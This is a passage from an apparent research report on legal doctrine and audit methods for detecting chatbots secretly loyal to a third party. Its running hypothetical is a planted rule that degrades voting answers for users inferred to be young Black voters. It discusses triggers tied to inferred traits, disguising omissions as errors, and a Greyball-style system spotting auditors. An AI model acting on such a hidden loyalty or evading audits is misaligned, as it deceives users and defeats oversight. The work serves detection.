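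The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a geographical proxy in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). CHEZ, an electricity company, had put the meters in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa on pylons at a height of six to seven metres, compared with 1.7 metres in other districts. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery in the district, couldn't read her meter to check bills she thought were too high. CHEZ argued that the height prevented tampering and illegal connections.

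Nikolova and some of the other residents were not Roma. The CJEU held that she could still rely on the law, because it protects anyone who suffers from a measure based on ethnic origin. If the meters were placed high because of most residents' ethnicity, the practice was direct discrimination against everyone in the district, including those who were not Roma.

The court also listed evidence that could support such a finding. CHEZ put meters on pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had said in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering, but offered no proof when the Bulgarian court asked for it. It also treated every resident as a suspect for years. Facts like these could create a presumption of discrimination, and CHEZ would then have to prove that ethnicity played no part. The case never reached that stage. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ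 Electricity*, CHEZ agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court gave its final judgment.

British courts use a stricter test for the proxy itself. In *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct sex discrimination because the only people who lost out from the age difference were men, those aged 60 to 64. The test required the rule to disadvantage only men, though not all of them.

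Support for gay marriage failed this test in the UK Supreme Court's *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018). A Belfast bakery had refused to make Gareth Lee a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The lower courts found discrimination based on sexual orientation, and the trial judge thought support for gay marriage was inseparable from sexual orientation. The Supreme Court disagreed because people of every orientation support gay marriage. The bakery would have refused the same cake to a straight customer and would have sold Lee a cake without the message.

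A rule about historically Black colleges would fail the British test too, since some of their students are not Black. But a court needs this test only when the defendant's stated criterion is not the protected trait. If the planted rule refers to users who seem Black, the criterion is race, and the reasoning in *Coffey* applies.

The CJEU has been more flexible than the British courts. Weerts and colleagues discuss its ruling in *WABE* (2021) that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct religious discrimination, because some religions require clothing that counts as a large sign. The match with religion is not exact, since some people wear large signs for political reasons. They also argue that several features can form a proxy together. If a school once admitted only boys, "attended this school" and "is over a certain age" could together identify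 only men, though neither does alone. In the running example, a college, a dialect and a mention of a first election could together identify young Black voters, though less exactly.

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, or how well a feature reveals the trait, from proxy use, or whether the feature changes the decision to someone's disadvantage. A face-recognition system may have enough information to infer skin colour but never use it against anyone. In an audit, the inference rate corresponds roughly to capacity and the true effect to use.

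A variable that predicts a protected trait poorly on average can still predict it almost perfectly for some people. Weerts and colleagues examined 1994 US census data using mutual information, a measure that runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. The mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household was only 0.271. Yet almost everyone listed as a husband was male, and almost everyone listed as a wife was female. The other relationship categories lowered the score because they reveal little about sex. Similarly, an auditor who measured only how well dialect predicts race across all users could overlook a few phrases that identify Black users almost perfectly.

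A decision uses a feature only if the feature significantly influences the outcome, though it doesn't have to be the main cause. The feature must also be a reason for the outcome, not just part of the background. In the British case *B v. A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man, but she lost because the tribunal found that the reason for her dismissal was the end of the relationship.

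The table applies these rules to three reasons the student might get an incomplete answer, assuming some discrimination law covers the assistant.

| Reason for the incomplete answer | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone planted a rule about users who seem Black | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination, even if the guess is wrong | Direct discrimination |
| Someone planted a rule about certain colleges because their students are mostly Black | Disparate treatment, with proof of that intention | Direct discrimination if race was the reason, although the colleges are not an exact proxy | Direct discrimination, on the reasoning in *CHEZ* |
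| The model handles her dialect badly and nobody planned it | At most disparate impact | Probably indirect discrimination, which the supplier can try to justify | Probably indirect discrimination, which the supplier can try to justify |

### Sensitive data that nobody stated

European data law also restricts inferences. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, bans processing data that reveal someone's race, politics, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their interests. The authorities published some of the declarations online, including the name of the official's partner. The CJEU held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing sensitive data.

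In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the same court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. A chatbot company that recorded a guess about a user's ethnicity or politics would therefore struggle to defend itself by saying the guess was wrong or accidental. It is less clear how the rule applies to a guess that exists only in the model's activations while it produces an answer. The GDPR's list of sensitive data does not include age or sex.

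The same rules can obstruct audits, because an auditor who wants real messages from people of known ethnicity has to process sensitive data too. Under a limited exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them.

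The original exception would help little with party P's assistant. The Act lists systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but this classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and the supplier would describe this one as a neutral source of information. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by inventing test users, since their messages contain no information about a real person.

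### American law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, then told its staff to close remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

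The same administration has taken a broad view of intentional proxies. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the attorney general warned recipients of federal money that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting are unlawful if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait. The attorney general was mainly targeting programmes that favour minorities, but the principle would apply equally to party P's rule. Proving intention now matters more, and an audit of answers alone is poor evidence of it.

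States have not filled the gap consistently. Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in 2024. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a law that mostly requires transparency.

The leading private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed because Workday might be acting as an agent of the employers that use its software. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40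 or over.

Mobley's applications listed his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college that Karvonen and Marks used as a cue in their study. Their study doesn't show what Workday's software did with that information.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

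impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

The city requires auditors to use the sex and race that applicants reported, and does not let them infer missing ones. This keeps guesses out of the audit data, but the audit might miss a tool that acts on its own guesses. Suppose a tool selects 25% of the applicants it infers to be Black and 50% of everyone else, and that it makes this inference for one in five Black applicants and no White ones. Its selection rate for Black applicants is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%. Dividing that by the 50% rate for White applicants gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Under a common federal rule of thumb, only a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, so the tool would look acceptable even though it halved the chances of every applicant it inferred to be Black.

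Most chatbot users never tell the company their race, so an auditor would have to estimate it before calculating any ratio for real conversations.

### What auditors can borrow

Elauf did not say why she wore a headscarf, Coffey did not claim to be disabled, and Nikolova was not Roma. In each case the court looked at what the decision-maker believed or why it had acted. An audit that follows this reasoning should vary what the model infers about the user and check that the inference changed. A stated-identity audit tests only how the model treats people who declare a trait, and none of these three had done that.

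The auditor should compare users by inferred race as well as actual race, because the assistant can infer a user's race incorrectly. Party P's rule would harm a White student at a historically Black college if the assistant took her to be Black. If the auditor sorted users only by actual race, her bad answer would raise the rate of bad answers among White users and make the racial gap look smaller.

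In *CHEZ*, Nikolova had to present facts that suggested discrimination, but she did not have to prove what the company was thinking. The company then had to explain itself. If party P's assistant gave incomplete answers to users who seemed young and Black only in closely fought counties, that would be such a fact. A civic group could write a similar rule into its contract, requiring the supplier to open its training data and access logs to an investigator if a gap above an agreed size went unexplained.

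### Traits and services without protection

A hidden loyalty could depend on traits that discrimination law does not cover. A company might want a model to mislead a rival's employees, and a government might want one to mislead journalists. No general discrimination law bars discrimination based on a person's employer.

Legal protection for political opinions varies. Northern Ireland bans discrimination by political opinion in the supply of goods and services, as the UK Supreme Court notes in *Lee v Ashers*. American federal law has no such general rule for private businesses, but it does restrict governments, even when they are mistaken about a person's views. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), superiors demoted a police officer who had been seen collecting a campaign sign for his mother. The US Supreme Court held that he could sue although he had not supported the candidate.

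Party P could take advantage of this gap. It wants to discourage people who vote against it, and race is only a means of finding them. A rule based on how a user seems likely to vote would affect many of the same people, and party P could say that race had nothing to do with it. The Supreme Court made that defence easier in disputes over electoral districts in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), where it required challengers to separate race from party preference when the two are closely correlated, and presumed that the legislature had acted in good faith.

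The student can get little help from her age either, because the federal law against age discrimination in employment protects only people aged 40 or over. If the assistant mistreats only users who are both young and Black, a claim based on either trait alone could be weaker. Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act would cover combinations of two traits, but more than a decade after Parliament passed it, no government had brought it into force.

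Whether discrimination law applies depends on the service as much as the trait. Title VII covers employment, and the federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. Neither was written for a free website about voting. The EU directive at issue in *CHEZ* is broader, since it covers discrimination based on race and ethnic origin in services available to the public.

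### A duty of loyalty

Another approach would be to regulate whom an assistant serves, whatever it infers about the user. In a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The companies would have to act in the user's best interests and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest, much as a lawyer must for a client. Genasci Smith and colleagues also worry that an agent with access to someone's accounts could infer that the person is ill, short of money or an immigrant.

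The duty would impose at least four obligations on companies. They would have to disclose business relationships that could influence the agent's choices. They could not let the agent steer users towards the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data the agent collected only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. And they would need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

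Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone is too weak, because users can't see which options an agent rejected or how it chose. They also argue that existing law won't create the duty by itself. The law treats software as a tool, and users don't control the developer closely enough to make the developer their legal agent, so Congress would have to act. A bill Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would ban agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment, but it is still a discussion draft.

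A duty like this would avoid several of the problems with discrimination law. It wouldn't matter whether party P's rule depended on race, likely vote or employer, or how closely a user's college correlates with race. An auditor would have to show that the assistant served someone else by withholding something the user needed. That would still be difficult, since ordinary errors produce the same omissions, but she wouldn't have to show that the victims belonged to a protected group.

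The proposal as written would not cover party P's assistant, however. It applies only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and the assistant only answers questions. It would also begin with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. It bans steering users only toward the company's own products and commercial partners, and party P is neither. Congress could draft the duty more broadly, but it would then apply to a huge number of ordinary chatbot answers, and courts would have to decide what each user's best interests were.

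A further objection is that companies already owe duties to their shareholders. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized an earlier proposal to make online platforms "information fiduciaries", arguing that a company can't be loyal to its users when its profits depend on exploiting them. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and finance companies already balance such duties. This is a reasonable answer for a company that knows about the conflict. It is less helpful if a rogue employee planted the loyalty, because the company may not know about the conflict. A duty to secure the training process would fit that case better.

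Enforcement would also be difficult. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that users usually can't see a breach and that each would lose too little to justify a lawsuit. They therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and whoever built party P's assistant designed the omission to look like an ordinary mistake.

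## How have employers, landlords and platforms been tested for treatment based on unstated traits?

A landlord who turns away Black callers can say that the flat is already taken, and no single caller can tell whether that is true. To find out, researchers have matched applicants approach the same landlord and compare the replies. They later used this method with employers and online platforms, and much of it also applies to chatbots. But insiders, not an audit, exposed the closest precedent for party P's assistant, an Uber program that recognised officials and showed them a false version of its app.

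### Employers

Early tests of employers sent trained actors to job interviews in matched pairs. Critics pointed out that two people always differ in more than race, and that the actors knew what the study was for. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by sending only résumés. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received two strong résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random carried a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

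Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.3 percentage points for White names, but by only 0.5 points for Black names.

These results are weak evidence about any particular employer. Employers called nobody back for 83% of the advertisements. About 8% of employers favoured the White names and 3.5% favoured the Black ones, but each received at most four résumés, so many of those differences could be chance.

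To identify which firms discriminate, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 very large companies. Each company's jobs were in different counties, and each job received up to eight applications. Across 83,643 applications, a Black name lowered the chance of hearing from the employer within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% to 23%. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 firms discriminated against Black applicants, and their method should produce at most about one false positive among those firms.

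Men and women heard back equally often overall, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates would have found no problem. Party P's assistant could also look fair if the auditor averaged its answers over every topic and county, so she should repeat the test many times within each topic and county.

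Tests are much easier to repeat on a chatbot. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to avoid making employers suspicious, whereas an auditor can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times in an afternoon. Scoring the replies is harder, because an employer either calls back or doesn't, while an auditor can recognise an omission only if she knows what a complete answer contains. A current language model may also be more likely to detect the test, because its training data probably includes accounts of the experiment, whereas employers in 2001 had no reason to be wary of the name Lakisha.

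### What a name conveys

A name test works only if the decision-maker notices what the name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked distinctive names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped names that many people didn't associate with the expected race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were much more common among Black men.

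In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) ran a much larger check with 7,881 people in the United States. He used 80 first names given mostly to Black children in New York birth records, and varied the surname.

| Names | Share of answers that said "Black" |
|---|---|
| First name only | 75.0% |
| With a surname common among Black Americans, such as Washington | 82.5% |
| With a surname common among White Americans, such as Becker | 66.5% |
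| First names whose bearers' mothers had the least education (lowest quarter) | 91.8% |
| First names whose bearers' mothers had the most education (highest quarter) | 59.5% |

The last two rows present a dilemma, because the names that people recognise most reliably as Black also tend to come from less educated families. DaQuan and Jabari are about equally distinctive, since 92% of the children with either name have Black mothers, but 13% of DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of Jabaris'. An auditor who wants a strong cue to race may therefore also be giving a cue to class. If she avoids the most recognisable names, her cue to race is weaker. Suppose a decision-maker penalised everyone it took to be Black by 10 points, and never took anyone with a White name to be Black. At the recognition rates in the table, the gap would be 9.2 points for the first group of names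 and 6 for the second.

Gaddis thinks this could explain why studies disagree. Three teams tested how employers responded to degrees from for-profit colleges, at around the same time and in many of the same cities. The team that signalled race by combining ordinary first names with Black surnames found no racial discrimination. He acknowledges that the studies also differed in other ways.

Some evidence suggests that class is not the main reason for the callback gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callback rates between first names of the same race and sex. Neither result rules out a modest effect of class, especially on decision-makers other than employers.

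Surveying people about a name can't show whether a model will infer race from it. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took at most about a third of users with typically Black names to be Black, so an auditor has to check her names on the model she is testing. Bertrand and Mullainathan could survey passers-by, but they had no way to ask the employers they tested what race they had assumed.

### Landlords

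John Baugh, a Black linguist, had trouble renting an apartment near San Francisco and turned the experience into an experiment. Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999) describe it in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*. Baugh had grown up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles and could speak African American English, Chicano English (a dialect associated with Mexican Americans) and standard American English. He called each landlord three times, once in each dialect, varying the order and waiting at least half an hour between calls. He gave a different name and return number each time but always began with the same sentence, saying he was calling about the apartment in the paper. The table shows how often he got an appointment.

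| Area | White share of population | African American English | Chicano English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

Standard English did about equally well everywhere, while the other two dialects did much worse in the Whiter areas. In East Palo Alto, African American English did best, so an auditor who telephoned only there would have concluded that landlords preferred Black callers. A hidden loyalty could also vary by place if party P cared only about closely fought counties.

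Using one speaker removed most of the differences between callers, but Baugh knew the purpose of the calls and where he was calling, so he might have sounded less friendly or exaggerated a dialect without meaning to. To check the dialects, Purnell and colleagues played recordings of Baugh and 20 other speakers to 421 students, who identified each speaker's sex and chose one of three ethnic groups. They classified Baugh as intended 84% of the time for African American English, 91% for Chicano English and 86% for standard English, similar to their results for the other speakers. This makes exaggeration less likely, but his tone could still have differed during the real calls.

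When 50 other students heard only Baugh's "hello", they named the right dialect 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They identified the Chicano English "hello" 80% of the time but the African American English one only 46% of the time, mistaking it for standard English almost as often.

In the table, Chicano English got the fewest appointments in four of the five areas. Purnell and colleagues point out that Baugh's Chicano English may simply have been easier to recognise, so the result doesn't show that landlords were most prejudiced against Hispanic callers. Similarly, an auditor who finds a larger gap for one group of chatbot users than for another can't tell whether the model is more biased against that group without knowing how often it recognised each group.

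A text chatbot will often have less evidence of a user's background than a landlord who hears a caller say "hello", because a typed message has no accent and a one-line question about voter registration may contain no feature of any dialect. But an auditor can put the same question to a chatbot in two dialects, seconds apart and in separate sessions, with no risk that the first exchange influences the second answer.

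### Five ways to audit a platform

Software that secretly favours its owner is older than the web. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes the case of SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines owned and travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American's employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight listed, and they adjusted the ranking to put American's flights first, even when those flights were longer and more expensive. When the US Congress questioned the company's president, he said that favouring its own flights was the reason it had built the system. In 1984, regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

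SABRE treated all travel agents alike, so any of them could notice the problem. Platforms that personalise their results are harder to check because users see different results. Sandvig and colleagues compare five kinds of audit.

| Audit | What the auditor does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | Harmful behaviour may appear only when the algorithm runs on particular data |
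| Noninvasive user audit | Asks ordinary users what the platform showed them | Users differ in many ways and misremember |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated queries and records the results | Nothing varies at random, so causes are hard to establish |
| Sock-puppet audit | Has software pose as users with chosen traits | It deceives the platform and may break its terms |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as test users | It costs more |

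Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, mainly because they feared that using software to pose as a user might break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. They thought paying a person to do the same thing probably would not. A federal court eased this worry in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), holding that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law, though companies can still close an auditor's accounts.

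The sock-puppet audit is the natural choice for a chatbot because software can both write and send the messages. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, building browsing profiles associated with particular demographic groups. They also describe how to verify these profiles, which is the equivalent of checking that people recognise a name. A code audit would reveal little about party P's assistant. Sandvig and colleagues doubted in 2014 that auditors would find a line of code instructing a platform to discriminate by race, and a language model's behaviour doesn't come from lines of code.

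Researchers who audited landlords and employers traditionally measured how common discrimination was, rather than trying to prove that a particular landlord or employer was guilty of it. In a platform audit, researchers usually accuse one company, which has the money and motive to resist. Sandvig and colleagues expected guilty companies to resist most.

### Advertisements that nobody targeted

Facebook's advertising system treated people differently by race and sex even when advertisers didn't ask it to. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements and gave Facebook the same target audience for each. In the most extreme cases, ads for timber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

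Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw an advertisement but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using public voter records from North Carolina, they built an audience in which all the White voters lived in one set of regions and all the Black voters in another. They could then work out the racial mix from Facebook's report on where it had shown the advertisement. They also built a version with the regions swapped, to separate the effect of race from that of place. They could not infer race for the deliveries that fell outside both sets of regions, which were about 10% of the total.

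Price can cause part of such a skew. The audience for one advertisement went from over 55% men on a very low budget to under 45% on a high one, apparently because women cost more to reach. Users' reactions could also contribute, if men clicked on some advertisements more often and the system learned from that. To test this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but Facebook still delivered the advertisements differently. Its software had evidently classified the images and predicted who would be interested before anyone could react to them.

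Facebook's system targeted ads at people likely to click, so the results could be skewed without anyone having planned it. A skewed result is therefore poor evidence of an intention to discriminate.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) explain Ali and colleagues' method of comparing paired advertisements in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. An auditor runs two advertisements at the same time for the same audience, so that prices and the mix of people online affect both equally. Any difference between the two comes from the delivery algorithm. An auditor of a chatbot should likewise alternate between her two groups of test users, since the supplier might change the model overnight. A change of that kind spoiled States United's comparison of two browsing histories.

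Unlike an advertising platform, a chatbot answers everyone who asks, so an auditor can at least obtain the answer and read it. Facebook decides whether to show someone an advertisement, and people who never see it have nothing to report.

### Removing the protected attributes

In 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by fair-housing groups and changed its Lookalike Audiences tool. Advertisers gave the tool a list of people, such as existing customers, and it found other users with similar characteristics. For housing, job and credit advertisements, Facebook replaced it with a version that ignored age, gender, religious and political views, school, postcode and some other profile fields.

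Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the new tool was fairer than the old one. They gave both tools lists of 10,000 voters with a known mix of men and women, then ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, the old tool's audience was 96.1% female and the new tool's was 91.2% female. When it contained only men, the old tool's audience was over 99% male and the new tool's was over 95% male. The results for age were similar. They also used a list of Facebook's own employees, as an employer might if it wanted applicants resembling its current staff, and the resulting audience was mostly men aged 25 to 34.

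Facebook's new tool looked for people who behaved like those on the list, and men and women behave differently enough online for this to reproduce the list's gender skew. Race was harder to measure because Facebook didn't report it, but estimates by Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest that the tool could skew by race too. They don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement.

Deleting stated identities from prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did, therefore does not guarantee that the model treats everyone alike. But Facebook's tool had years of users' behaviour to draw on. When a chatbot has only one short conversation, deleting a stated trait may remove most of what the model could have inferred about the user.

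### Greyball

In March 2017, Mike Isaac of *The New York Times* reported that Uber identified officials who might be investigating it and showed them a false version of its app. Current and former employees described the program, called Greyball, and supplied documents. Uber had begun operating in some cities without permission, and inspectors there tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. To identify inspectors, Uber watched for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app near government offices, checked whether their payment cards came from institutions such as police credit unions, and searched social media. Users it tagged might see cars that didn't exist, or no cars at all.

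The transport bureau in Portland, Oregon, later found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts in December 2014, 16 of which belonged to government officials. Uber had refused at least 29 ride requests from the city's inspectors. The company first defended Greyball as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including those who threatened drivers. Within a week of the article, it said it would stop using the program against regulators.

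Greyball meets most of the definition of a hidden loyalty, although it wasn't part of a language model. Uber built it deliberately, told neither users nor officials about it, and used it to advance its own interests. It activated based on Uber's belief about who the user was, which the user had not stated. An inspector who compared apps with a colleague might have seen the same false cars on both phones, because Uber had tagged both users.

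Greyball shows that a system can also infer that a user is an auditor. Someone who tests party P's assistant from a university network, on an account paid for by an audit firm, may get the answers meant for auditors even if every message reads like a young Black voter's. Auditors therefore also need accounts, networks and devices like those of ordinary users.

In other ways, Greyball was easier to expose than a loyalty inside a model would be. Uber marked particular accounts, which left a record that Portland could later obtain. A model can infer a user's traits during a conversation without recording them. Employees also knew about Greyball and could talk to a journalist, but if one person slipped a loyalty into the training data, no one else might know about it. However, Uber had location and payment data on its customers, while an assistant on a civic group's website might have little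 more than the text of a question to infer from.

### Estimating the traits of real users

Instead of inventing users, an auditor might examine real conversations, but she would seldom know the users' race. American banks, health researchers and tax analysts have the same difficulty with their records. They commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. The formula is

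P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ [P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′)]

Here P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who are of race *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of people of race *r* who live in neighbourhood *g*. The denominator sums over every race *r*′ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in a certain neighbourhood. The probability that a person with that surname who lives there is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. That assumption would fail if, for example, prosperous families who share a surname clustered in one suburb.

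An auditor can use these probabilities to classify everyone above a threshold, such as 50%, as Black. Or she can count the person in the example as 67% Black and 33% White when she calculates each group's average. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, shows how both methods can mislead. The direction of the error depends on what the decisions respond to.

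Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, and all the other residents are White. The auditor knows only where each user lives. In the first row of the table, a chatbot gives incomplete answers to 30% of Black users and 10% of White users, regardless of where they live. In the second row, it gives incomplete answers to 30% of users in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 10% of users in the other, regardless of race.

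| What the answers depend on | True racial gap | Estimate with a threshold | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's race | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |
| The user's neighbourhood | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |

With a threshold, the auditor treats every resident of the mostly Black neighbourhood as Black and simply compares the two neighbourhoods. This understates the gap if the chatbot responds to race and overstates it if the chatbot responds to place. The error in the weighted estimate for Black users is

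error = −E[Cov(*B*, *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*B* = 1)

where *B* is 1 for a Black user, *Y* is 1 for an incomplete answer and *Z* is the information used to estimate race. The covariance measures whether Black users still do worse than their White neighbours. In the second row they don't, so the error is zero. In the first row they do, and the auditor estimates that Black users get incomplete answers 23.6% of the time when the true figure is 30%. She also overestimates the rate for White users by the same amount.

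Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested both methods on mortgage applications from people whose race was known, using location to estimate it. The threshold method usually overstated the gap, by an amount that varied a lot with the threshold chosen, while the weighted method tended to understate it. Party P's rule resembles the first row, because it responds to signs of race within a conversation and could give two neighbours different answers. In that case, both methods would make the rule look milder than it is.

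Auditors outside a company often can't weight individual people because platforms report only totals. Imana and colleagues propose measuring how often estimates of race are wrong in a population whose race is known, then correcting the platform's totals for the expected errors. They tested this on simulated advertisements. Without the correction, audits missed real skews when the sample or the skew was small, and the correction recovered them. They also cite a study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues, in which estimated race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated racial disparities but could still help identify their direction.

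Companies use such estimates both to test and to correct their own systems. After the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over skewed advertising, Meta agreed in 2022 to build a system that uses BISG to estimate the racial mix of an advertisement's audience and adjusts delivery. It introduced the system for housing in January 2023 and for jobs and credit later that year. Imana and colleagues say it is unclear whether the system allows for errors in the estimates.

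Airbnb, the home-rental company, has people label the race they perceive from users' names and photos, and it uses these labels to measure racial discrimination against its users. This is closer to what an auditor of party P's assistant needs than BISG, which estimates a user's actual race. BISG helps to show whether Black users get worse answers, but the rule acts on the race the model infers. The auditor would still have to replace the human labels with the model's own inferences, since people and models can read the same message differently.

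BISG also needs a surname and an address, and the assistant asks for neither. Some voters will type their address to find a polling place, and the auditor could estimate their race, within the legal limits on handling sensitive data. The auditor could not do this for a student who only asks how to register.

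## How should an audit signal identity without stating it?

An auditor can signal identity by asking an assistant the same question in the words of many different people. She then has to find out what the assistant inferred about each person and whether the people who got worse answers are the ones somebody would want to mislead. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have combined them in an audit of a chatbot.

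### Who might want whom treated differently

The auditor can't test every trait, so she should begin with motives. *AI Integrity* (2026) profiles possible attackers by what they want, what they can do and what they would lose if caught. A state has few budget constraints and could break into a company's network or recruit its staff. An insider already has access to the training data and might act out of ideology or a grievance. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists senior officials in hostile and allied governments, AI executives and technical staff. It doesn't include political parties, so the auditor should add anyone who would gain from influencing the product she is auditing.

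For each principal, she then writes down which users it would want treated differently and on which questions. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Principal | Users it might target | Questions where it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Party P | Young Black voters | How to register |
| A foreign government | Journalists and exiles | How to secure a phone or protect a source |
| An executive at an AI company | Employees of rivals and regulators | Programming and legal research |
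| A retailer | Users who seem wealthy | What to buy |

Discrimination law doesn't protect most of these traits, so a standard fairness audit would leave them out. Vulnerability is another such trait. Srivastav and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues in which a model could answer most users appropriately but subtly steer its advice to those who seemed vulnerable.

A model could respond to endlessly many traits, but a loyalty is useful to a principal only if the trait picks out people the principal wants to influence. A principal would gain little, for example, from misinforming left-handed voters.

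### Collecting cues

The best cues come from messages written by real people. The civic group could recruit 100 young Black voters and 100 young White voters from the same counties and ask each to write to the assistant about registering, in the words they would normally use. With so many writers, one unusual message couldn't create an apparent difference between the groups.

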